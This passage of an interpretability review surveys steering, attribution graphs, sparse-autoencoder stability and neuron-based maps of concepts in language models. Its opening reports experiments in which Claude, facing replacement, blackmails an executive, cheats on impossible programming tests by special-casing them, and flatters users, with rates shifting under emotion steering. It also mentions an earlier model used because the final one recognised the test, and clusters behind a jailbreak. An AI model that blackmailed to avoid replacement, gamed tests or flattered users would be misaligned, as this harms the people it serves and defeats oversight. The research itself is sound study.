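It is a poor guide to Claude's behaviour under pressure. In one scenario, Claude plays a company's email assistant and learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version readily recognised the scenario as a test and so didn't blackmail anyone. In a second experiment, they gave Claude programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, and counted how often it cheated, which researchers call reward hacking. One task was to add up a list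 of 100,000 numbers faster than Python can. Claude could pass the tests by checking a few entries, assuming that all the numbers were evenly spaced, and applying a formula.

The table shows the results for the replacement scenario and the list task. The added or subtracted vector was 5% as long as a typical activation, a tenth of the strength used in the preference experiment.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
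|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven such programming tasks, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. With "calm", cheating fell from about 65% when suppressed to 10% when added. Adding a concept had the opposite effect to suppressing it, so general disruption can't explain the results. When the researchers added "desperate" on the list task, Claude cheated but its writing showed no obvious desperation. When they suppressed "calm", it wrote in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat.

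Other emotions didn't affect blackmail as their positions on the map would suggest. "Happy" and "sad" point in roughly opposite directions, but adding either one reduced blackmail. "Nervous" and "desperate" are both unpleasant and agitated, but subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more common, while subtracting "desperate" made it rarer. With less nervousness, Claude expressed fewer moral doubts. Adding a little anger made blackmail more likely, but adding a lot made it less likely, because Claude exposed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten.

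The researchers also tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, while subtracting them reduced it but made Claude harsher. In one example, a user claimed to have painted events before they happened. Claude normally suggested coincidence and memory errors, but with "loving" added it called the paintings a "profound gift". Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made Claude harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

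These experiments show that emotion directions can change important behaviour. They are weaker evidence about neighbourhoods, because an emotion's effect depended on the situation and couldn't be predicted from its pleasantness or intensity.

### Steering with disease chapters

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a similar test with the directions they built for ICD chapters from hospital notes. They gave a model a discharge note and a list of the 17 chapters, each with a letter, and measured the probability of the correct letter. They then added the direction for the correct chapter at the last token. They tried ten strengths at every layer on half of the notes to find the best settings, and report results only for the other half.

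Steering raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.041 to 0.078 in the five Qwen models. In Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, it rose from 0.376 to 0.445. The increase was only 0.001 to 0.019 in the six Gemma models, and the confidence interval included zero for two of them.

The researchers used four controls, each of which changed one part of the experiment:

- They added a random direction of the same length, in case any push would help.
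- They added the direction for the wrong chapter, in case any medical push would help.
- They shuffled the chapter labels before building the directions, in case the procedure produces helpful directions even from meaningless groups.
- They added the vector that the model uses to score the correct letter, in case the chapter direction was just a disguised way of making that letter more likely.

Overall, random directions had a much smaller effect than chapter directions. The chapter directions were also almost at right angles to the letters' vectors, and adding the letters' vectors did not reproduce the chapter directions' effect.

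The researchers measure the chapter-specific effect by subtracting the effect of random directions from the effect of the chapter direction. This can overstate how much steering raises the probability. In the smallest pretrained Gemma model, the chapter-specific effect is 0.041, but steering along the chapter direction raised the probability by only 0.006. Most of the effect comes from the random directions, which lowered the probability by about 0.035. In two other Gemma models, the chapter direction did no better than a random one.

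The layer made a large difference. Chapters were about equally easy to tell apart at every depth, but in the Qwen models steering worked best between about 60% and 85% of the way through. In Qwen3-8B-Base, steering could move the probability by 0.283 in that range and by only 0.022 at another depth where the chapters were just as distinct. A clear map of diseases at one layer is therefore no guarantee that changing the activation there will do much. (In the Gemma models the best layers were early ones, so the range may not be general.)

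In a more realistic test, the models wrote their own diagnosis for 1,624 notes while the researchers added the direction for the correct chapter at every token. This produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. Adding a random direction didn't help, and adding the direction for the wrong chapter made the answers worse. The paper's summary attributes the gain to Qwen models, but its section on the experiment refers to three models from both families.

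The gain is small considering how much help the models got. The researchers chose each direction from the right answer, to imitate a hospital system that knows which department it serves, and counted a diagnosis as correct if it fell in the right chapter. Even with this hint, the models diagnosed only about 18 to 37 more notes correctly. Prompting seems to work at least as well. On the multiple-choice task, telling a model it was a specialist in the matching field raised its accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points.

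The wrong-chapter control could also test the map. If the model uses the distances between chapters, adding the direction for a neighbouring chapter should do less harm than adding the direction for a distant one.

### Which active features matter

Steering shows that a direction can change an answer, but many features are active on any prompt, and most may have little to do with the answer. When Claude 3 Sonnet was told that John wants to be alone and asked how he feels, it answered "sad". Templeton and colleagues looked for the features that mattered for that answer.

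They estimated each feature's contribution with a formula called attribution. Let $g$ be the gradient, which gives how fast the score for "sad" minus the score for "happy" rises as each entry of the activation increases. If feature $j$ has strength $h_j$ and decoder vector $d_j$, its attribution is

$$h_j\,(g \cdot d_j)$$

Suppose a feature for the word "alone" has strength 10 and $g \cdot d_j$ is 0.01, so its attribution is 0.1. A sadness feature with strength 2 and a product of 0.5 has an attribution of 1, so it matters ten times as much even though it is much less active.

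The feature with the highest attribution represented a wish to be alone, and the next represented sadness. The researchers switched off each active feature in turn, and the effects had a correlation of 0.8 with the attributions. When they instead ranked features by average strength, ignoring those that respond to the start of the text, the wish to be alone still came first. But the second feature detected the "be" in phrases such as "want to be", and the third detected the word "alone". A neighbourhood of the most active features would therefore have been a poor summary of how the model reached "sad".

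### Tracing a diagnosis

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to whole chains of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features across all layers, to imitate the computation of the model's neurons. For a given prompt, they could then calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones and draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows. They removed the unimportant parts of the graph and grouped the remaining features by hand.

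In the medical example, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The prompt asks which one other symptom to check for. Claude's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions.

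The graph begins with features for the patient's pregnancy, symptoms and test results. Together they activate pre-eclampsia features, with pregnancy contributing the most and blood pressure the second most. They also activate features for gallbladder and bile duct diseases, which can cause the same abdominal pain. The pre-eclampsia features then activate features for further symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis, including the two that Claude was most likely to name.

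To test this account, the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in Claude itself. The features for symptoms that would confirm pre-eclampsia switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is much better evidence of a reasoning step than steering the model towards a topic, because the features were active without intervention and suppressing them produced an answer that fits the rival diagnosis already in the graph.

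The experiment has weaknesses, some of which Lindsey and colleagues point out. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength, a harsher change than removing them. Their method also guarantees that some of the effects on other features will match the graph, so the change in Claude's answer is stronger evidence. The graph takes as given which earlier words the attention heads read from, so it can't explain that part. The case is also a textbook one. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes.

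Their other medical graphs are less clear. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, features for bleeding around the brain led Claude to ask about a stiff neck, which is a sensible question. But features for symptoms of meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not a likely diagnosis. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude asked about chest pain. Features for a possible heart attack contributed to this answer but received only weak input from any of the symptoms in the prompt. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude was comparing how likely chest pain would be under different diagnoses.

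Replacing a step with an alternative is a stronger test than suppressing it. The same paper does this with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answers "Austin", and the graph shows a path through Texas, along with a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". The equivalent for the pregnant patient would be to replace pre-eclampsia with another disease and see whether Claude asks about a symptom of that disease.

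Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested Gemma-2-2b on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Another language model grouped the features using their written descriptions and found a group for the middle step in 97 cases. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their strength raised it, including on questions Gemma had got wrong. Middle steps like these are therefore common for simple questions about capitals. On arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to capture how Gemma was known to calculate.

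### A group in a graph and a neighbourhood on a map

The groups in the pre-eclampsia graph are quite different from neighbourhoods. Pregnancy, headache and raised liver enzymes are grouped together because they are all evidence for a diagnosis, although they would probably be far apart on a map. Gallbladder disease is in a different ICD chapter from pre-eclampsia, but in this graph it is the main alternative diagnosis. A map centred on pre-eclampsia would probably show other complications of pregnancy nearby, whether or not they affected this answer.

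A feature's role also changes with the prompt. If the prompt said that the patient had pre-eclampsia and asked for a treatment, the same features would be part of the evidence, but their decoder vectors, and therefore their neighbours, would not change.

Features within a group are still related in meaning. Lindsey and colleagues grouped features for the word "pre-eclampsia", for its symptoms and for general discussion of the condition, and such features may well be neighbours on a map. A map could therefore help researchers assemble one step of a graph, but it doesn't show how one step influences the next.

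*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups features by role. It gives each feature a profile of what influences it and what it influences, then clusters the profiles. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this method found clusters responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, in this case to obtain harmful advice. Steering with these clusters changed the model's behaviour.

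### Looking for links with cosine similarity

If related features are close together, following features that point in similar directions from one layer to the next might reveal a model's steps. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* tested how many links between features this method would find in Pythia-160M, a small open model.

The study looked for cases in which a feature $s$, already in the residual stream, and a feature $u$, added by the next layer's neurons, together activate a target feature $t$. Candidates were scored by how much more active the target is when both are present than their separate effects would suggest. If $E[t]$ is the target's average strength, and $E[t \mid s]$ is its average when $s$ is active, the score is

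$$\frac{E[t \mid s,u] - E[t \mid s] - E[t \mid u] + E[t]}{\text{standard deviation of } t}$$

Suppose the target averages 0.1 overall, 0.3 when $s$ is active, 0.4 when $u$ is active, and 2.6 when both are. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is (2.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1)/0.5 = 4.

The experiment then removed $u$'s contribution wherever both features were active and measured the target again. Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 showed a strong effect, meaning a change of at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of these, neither $s$ nor $u$ had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. Even with a threshold of 0.4, a search by cosine would have missed 62.1% of them.

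For example, let $s$ point along (1, 0, 0), $u$ along (0, 1, 0) and the target along (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), so that $s$ and $u$ each have a cosine of 0.5 with the target. Suppose the target is active only when the reading along its direction exceeds 1.5. At strength 2, either feature alone gives a reading of 1, and both together give 2. Removing $u$ therefore switches the target off, although neither feature is especially close to it.

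When $u$ had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target, removing $u$ had a strong effect in 70.2% of triples, compared with 14.5% of all candidates. So a high cosine between these features makes a link likely, but a low one doesn't rule it out.

The 88% figure may overstate how often cosine fails. The score favours combined effects, which are inevitably hard to detect by comparing two features at a time. The same $u$ and $t$ can also appear in many triples with different partners, so the triples are not separate discoveries. In a check of only the 30,000 highest-scoring candidates on Gemma-3-4B, 53.6% of the strong effects fell below the 0.7 threshold. Ranking candidates by the cosine between $u$ and the target found 68.2% of them.

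The study also compared features from different dictionaries, one for each stage of the computation, whereas neighbours on a map usually come from a single layer. Two neighbours in one layer may not interact in a computation, as when a model uses the concept of asthma but not that of bronchitis. The result also undermines the inference that concepts far apart on the map don't interact, because distant concepts can work together.

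### One direction with four effects

All these experiments assume that a direction has a meaning, and that more of the direction produces more of the concept. Hewitt shows that this assumption can fail badly. He used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Which task it steers towards depends on the strength, and at each of four strengths it steers towards only one.

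In another experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task, and found that their sum steers it toward a third, unrelated task. This contradicts the idea that adding directions combines concepts, while the first experiment contradicts the idea that scaling a direction changes the intensity of a concept.

A direction can behave like this because the layers that read it are not linear. Suppose a later layer reads the strength $a$ of a direction and computes

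$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-3)$$

The result is 0 up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is 0 again from 3 onwards. If a second set of units responded only around a strength of 4 and promoted different words, the same direction would have two unrelated effects, depending on its strength.

Concept maps based on cosine similarity can't distinguish interventions that differ only in strength, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. Hewitt's vector has a cosine of 1 with itself at every strength, so a map would show four different interventions as a single point.

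One objection that people who want to keep using directions can raise is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent found them by searching a space of thousands of dimensions for a vector with a strange combination of effects, whereas a concept vector averaged from real text, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, comes from activations that the model actually produces. Hewitt answers that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than averaged ones. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely, and accepts that some definition may exclude his examples.

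Defenders can also fall back on the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that only some concepts are directions. Hewitt agrees that his experiments don't rule this out. He objects to relying on linearity when safety is at stake without checking that it holds for the concept and the range of strengths in question. He also grants that linear probes and steering often work, and that models have a surprising amount of linear structure.

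The steering experiments with emotions and diseases partly support both sides. Small amounts of "desperate" and "calm" had steady effects in opposite directions, as a defender would expect. But as steering strength increased, the effect of anger on blackmail rose and then fell, as did the benefit of a chapter direction in every model that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested. These vectors came from ordinary text, so deriving a direction that way doesn't guarantee that its effect is linear at every strength.

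The most defensible position is that a concept direction has a stable meaning over the range of strengths that occur in real text. Researchers could test this by measuring how far activations normally extend along a direction, steering only within that range, and checking whether the effect grows steadily and whether two directions combine as expected. They could also check whether any ordinary text produces activations like those Hewitt's vectors create. If none does, his examples are weak evidence about how models normally reason, though they still matter to anyone who steers a model outside that range.

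## How much of the map depends on the tool that drew it

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder once and map the features it learns. But training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. If a map shows how a language model arranges its concepts, the same neighbourhoods should appear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different start, and the same method shouldn't produce an equally convincing map from an untrained language model.

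### Training the same autoencoder twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the output of one layer of neurons in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in the seed, the random starting point of the run.

The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They did this once for the decoder vectors and once for the encoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

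If the neighbours of "asthma" were typical features, only about four of its ten nearest features in one Pythia dictionary would have a counterpart in the other. Further runs found more counterparts, but slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72. Its partner in the other dictionary was active on characters inside longer, often foreign, words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair as an illustration, so it may not be typical, but it shows how someone with only the second dictionary could wrongly conclude that Pythia had no concept for the abbreviated country names in these citations.

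Dictionaries shared more features when they were smaller or trained for longer, and ReLU autoencoders shared more features than TopK ones. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries came from ReLU autoencoders, which should make their neighbourhoods more repeatable, but the largest had about 260 times as many features as the Llama dictionaries, which should make its neighbourhoods less repeatable. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that the public Gemma-2 dictionaries all started from the same seed, which may partly explain why some features match from one Gemma layer to the next.

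### Stable regions with unstable landmarks

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them, so two runs shared about three quarters of their features on average. That is much higher than 42%, but these dictionaries were half the size and came from a different model and a different kind of activation, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

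Most features came back in nearly every run, a smaller group came back in almost none, and few were near the average. A feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares designs with about 60 active features per token.

| Autoencoder | Variance rebuilt | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
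| TopK, trained at several levels of sparsity | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The more repeatable designs reconstructed slightly less of the activations. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK features were unstable.

The unstable features were less important to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to offset this difference, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions and in 11% of those for stable features.

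An unstable feature may be one of several equally good ways to divide the same space. Suppose one dictionary has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). No feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none counts as shared, yet both dictionaries span the same three-dimensional space.

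Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by the unstable features of one run also accounted well for the unstable features of another. They reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and autoencoders recovered these in almost every run. The other 20 lay in one plane, and the learned features for these reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A curved concept, which a dictionary can tile in many ways, could cause the same instability. The researchers don't claim that all instability in real models arises this way.

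The regions in this study are far too large to show that neighbourhoods are stable even when their members aren't. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable features filled about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A region that size could hold a great many neighbourhoods, so we can't tell from this result whether the features around "asthma" stay together.

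Even if most features in one dictionary reappear in another, they may not keep the same neighbours. A feature counts as shared if its match in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows a shift of about 46 degrees. In the worst case, two shared features 20 degrees apart in one dictionary could have counterparts 111 degrees apart in the other. Most shared features match more closely than this, so the worst case should be rare. To check whether neighbours stay the same, researchers would have to match the features and then compare their lists of neighbours.

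One practical remedy is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and used the features that reappeared most often to initialise a new dictionary. After a short period of training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, with far fewer unstable features. A map made from such a pool would at least be based on features that recur across runs.

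### When one feature matches half of another

A yes-or-no count of shared features misses partial matches. To capture them, Suvorikova and colleagues assigned each feature an energy, its average squared strength, and calculated how to move all the energy in one dictionary onto the features of another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty per unit of energy is small if the two features are active on the same tokens and up to 2 if they never are.

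For a very small model trained on children's stories, two runs each produced a feature for words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first feature's energy went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's total. The second feature therefore covered nearly everything the first did, plus almost as much again. On a map, the first run's feature would correspond to only about half of the second's.

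The researchers then repeated the comparison on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a larger story model, with two dictionary sizes and five seeds for each. When they sorted the features by energy, the strongest features, which held half the energy, accounted for only 16% to 29% of the disagreement between runs. The weakest, which held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. This fits the GPT-2 result, where the unstable features were the rarer ones. A disease map would presumably be more reliable for common diseases than for rare ones, which are also the hardest for a researcher to check by eye.

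### Dictionaries for an untrained model

A dictionary can look meaningful even if the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same procedure as before. A language model then wrote descriptions of the features, and these could still score highly at predicting when each feature was active. The researchers cite a 2025 result that had already shown the same thing.

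An untrained network gives the word "however" a similar activation each time it appears, because the word starts from the same vector. An autoencoder can find that pattern, and a language model can describe it correctly. A good score for the description therefore shows that the feature responds to something consistent in the text, but it doesn't show that the network learned the concept.

The two models did differ in how reproducible their features were. A large set of features reappeared across seeds for the trained GPT-2, but the stable set collapsed for the random one. This held over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Features can therefore have readable labels even when the model is untrained, but most of them aren't repeatable. Results from Anthropic's scrambled one-layer model suggest that sensitivity to context is also lost without training.

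These controls test features one at a time. An equivalent control for neighbourhoods would take the nearest neighbours in a dictionary for a model with random weights and ask people how often they seem related. Some would seem related, because words that look alike or share pieces would get similar activations. If "asthma" and "asthmatic" are neighbours in both the random and the trained model, their closeness is no evidence of medical knowledge, but a link between "asthma" and "inhaler" that appears only in the trained model would be evidence of it.

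### What a label leaves out

Soon after Templeton and colleagues published the Claude 3 Sonnet features, readers objected to the name "Golden Gate Bridge". The name came from the text that activated the feature most strongly, but by the researchers' own scoring, a typical text that activated it at all had nothing to do with the bridge. If this is common, the labels on a neighbourhood map describe extreme cases, while the distances are between features that usually respond to something less specific.

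The main reply is that strong activations matter more. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, at strength 1 on 900 loosely related ones and at strength 10 on 100 that mention the bridge. By count, only 10% of its activity is about the bridge, so the label is poor. Weighted by strength, the share is 1,000 out of 1,900, or 53%. Weighted by energy, which is strength squared, it is 10,000 out of 10,900, or 92%, so the label is good by that measure.

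Energy is a reasonable choice if the aim is to rebuild activations, because strong features contribute more to them, but it is less convincing as a measure of what the model uses. A later layer could combine a weak activation of a bridge feature with another signal, such as a travel feature, and a label based on the strongest examples would not show this.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tested hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features with the largest average share of a token's total activation were harder to interpret than the rest and more often duplicated one another. In half the autoencoders, the ten most frequently active features supplied at least 7.8% of the total activation, and in some they supplied over 30%. So the features that contribute most to the activations may also have the least trustworthy names, and weighting features by strength makes this problem worse.

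The paper also points out that a common way of scoring labels, which uses random test passages, can fail to detect an incomplete label. Suppose a feature is active on two unrelated subjects, Socrates and Los Angeles, and on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of passages will probably contain neither subject. The label "Socrates" then correctly predicts that the feature will be inactive throughout the sample, so the test doesn't reveal that the label leaves out Los Angeles.

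### Flattening the map

Plotting thousands of dimensions on a page causes errors of its own, even if every feature and label is right. Suppose PCA has kept the first two of five dimensions, and three concepts have these vectors:

- asthma: (2, 1, 1, 1, 1)
- bronchitis: (3, 1, 1, 1, 1)
- carburettor: (2, 1, −1, −1, −1)

In the full space, asthma is 1 unit from bronchitis and 3.46 units from carburettor. On the page, asthma is still 1 unit from bronchitis but lies exactly on top of carburettor. The three hidden dimensions may each vary less than the two on the page, but together they account for most of the distance. The main plane of the emotion map for Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaves out more than half of the variance, so concepts that are far apart in the full space could also appear close together there.

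A flat map can also break up a real cluster. Suppose "lung disease" has twelve special cases, each 1 unit away from it in a direction perpendicular to the others. Any two special cases are then 1.41 units apart. On a page, at most four points can be within 1 unit of a centre and at least 1.41 units from one another. The map therefore has to place the special cases too close together or move most of them away from "lung disease", where they may end up beside something unrelated. UMAP has the same limitation.

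Anyone with the original vectors can measure how much the flat map distorts neighbourhoods by counting how many of each feature's ten nearest neighbours in the full space are also among its ten nearest on the map. Flattening affects the visible clusters and gaps, but not lists of neighbours computed from cosines, such as the ones around the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

### Maps made of regions

Some researchers have replaced the features themselves. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into regions, using a statistical method called a mixture of factor analyzers. Each region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and ten directions, the columns of $W_k$, along which its activations vary most. An activation in the region is approximately

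$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

where $z$ gives the position along the ten directions. If the centre for a disease region is (5, 5, 2) and one of its directions is (0, 0, 1), the activation (5, 5, 0.5) is the centre plus −1.5 times that direction. The method learns the regions without labels, by making the observed activations as probable as possible. An activation can be shared between regions, in proportion to how well each one explains it.

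Closeness on this map is the straight-line distance between the centres of regions. Regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings were neighbours and together covered a broader area for emotions. The researchers also measured how often neighbouring regions share a theme, which the maps of Claude 3 Sonnet had left open. They took 670 regions from models with about 8,000 each, and GPT-5 mini judged how many of each region's three nearest neighbours had the same theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%, which works out at 39% of all neighbours. This figure would be more informative with the same count for randomly chosen regions, but taken at face value it suggests that neighbourhoods exist, though neighbours often differ in theme.

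The two models' maps also had different kinds of region. Gemma's regions were often narrow, such as one for the word "in" in various contexts, and became narrower as their number grew. Llama's mostly covered broad subjects such as films, even with 32,000 regions. A neighbourhood in Gemma may therefore be a set of contexts for one word, while in Llama it is more likely to be a set of topics.

Shafran and colleagues argue that regions are easier to interpret than features. They broke down 50 activations with each method and weighted the parts by size. On average, 96% of a region-based breakdown made sense in context, compared with 29% for public sparse autoencoders. But the two tests differed. An autoencoder feature passed if its published description fitted the text, so a good feature could fail because its description was poor. The position inside a region passed if human judges saw a common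 theme among the nearest activations there. Moving an activation towards a region's centre also steered the models better in most settings, and in Gemma the median score was about twice that for autoencoder features.

Learned features still have an advantage when a text combines concepts. A French question about asthma can activate three features, for French, questions and asthma, and the same three can combine with other features in other texts. A region-based map has to place the text mainly in one region and explain the rest as variation inside it. With thousands of concepts in thousands of combinations, such a map would need a huge number of regions or leave out most combinations.

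### The case for neurons

The other alternative is to use the model's own neurons. Rotating the residual stream can leave a model's behaviour unchanged, but rotating its neurons would not, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a single number. This makes neurons the obvious candidates for natural units, if a model has any.

The standard reason for not using neurons, given by Anthropic (2023), is that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to apparently unrelated things. The classic example, from the image model Inception v1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In Anthropic's one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and the median learned feature scored 12.

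*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original examples. He attributes the messy late layers of Inception v1 to flaws in its architecture. With ordinary improvements and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

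For language models, the essay relies on early audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks the offshoots grow during training as a neuron generalises. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

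Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far down into weak activations one looks. Whether "Golden Gate Bridge" is a fair label for a feature depends on the same judgement. Someone who knows how the "do it yourself" neuron developed will see one job where somebody else might see two. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

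In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped the computations each neuron takes part in. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

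Their descriptions of neurons did well in three tests. Given a description, a model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. Research agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens. The accuracy figure is the least impressive, because almost any description is enough to distinguish a passage about Colorado from a random one. The repair test is stronger evidence because it depends on how the model uses the neuron.

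*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has a single function, which the automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

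### How clean the neurons are

All the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but they have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

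The post also reports that some of the neatness in mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. In two such models, the neurons looked selective mainly because the router sent them similar tokens. Sorting the tokens with k-means instead made the neurons look almost as selective. The test did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the route depends less on the token itself. That model has one group of neurons that processes every token. The original figure for the share of neurons kept, 7.8%, left this group out, and counting it raised the share to about 18%.

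The best argument for keeping learned features is that a description requiring 286,000 neurons for one token is no use to a person, even if each neuron is clear. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary used fewer than 300 features per token, although it covered only one layer and left part of the activation unexplained. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. These results are compatible because a circuit includes only the units that matter for one answer, while keeping the loss within a limit requires the units that matter for every possible next word.

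Practical tests have so far not clearly favoured either side. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. Neurons worked about as well as trained directions for steering.

### What a map of neurons would look like

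If the case for neurons holds up, the landmarks on a map would no longer depend on a random seed. Two teams studying the same model would start with the same list of neurons and only have to agree on labels. The vector a neuron adds to the residual stream would replace the decoder vector, so the cosine formula would still apply. A neuron with two poles would need two entries pointing in opposite directions. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a single map might cover much of the model, whereas dictionaries usually require one per layer.

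A neuron's neighbours would depend on whether the map compares neurons by their output vectors or by the text that activates them. A map of output vectors groups neurons by what they contribute, so the "John" neuron would be near neurons that produce other names. A map based on activating text would put it near neurons that respond to text about the Bible and about computer security. Someone who wants to know which concepts a model associates might prefer the map based on text, while someone who wants to predict the model's answers should prefer the map of output vectors.

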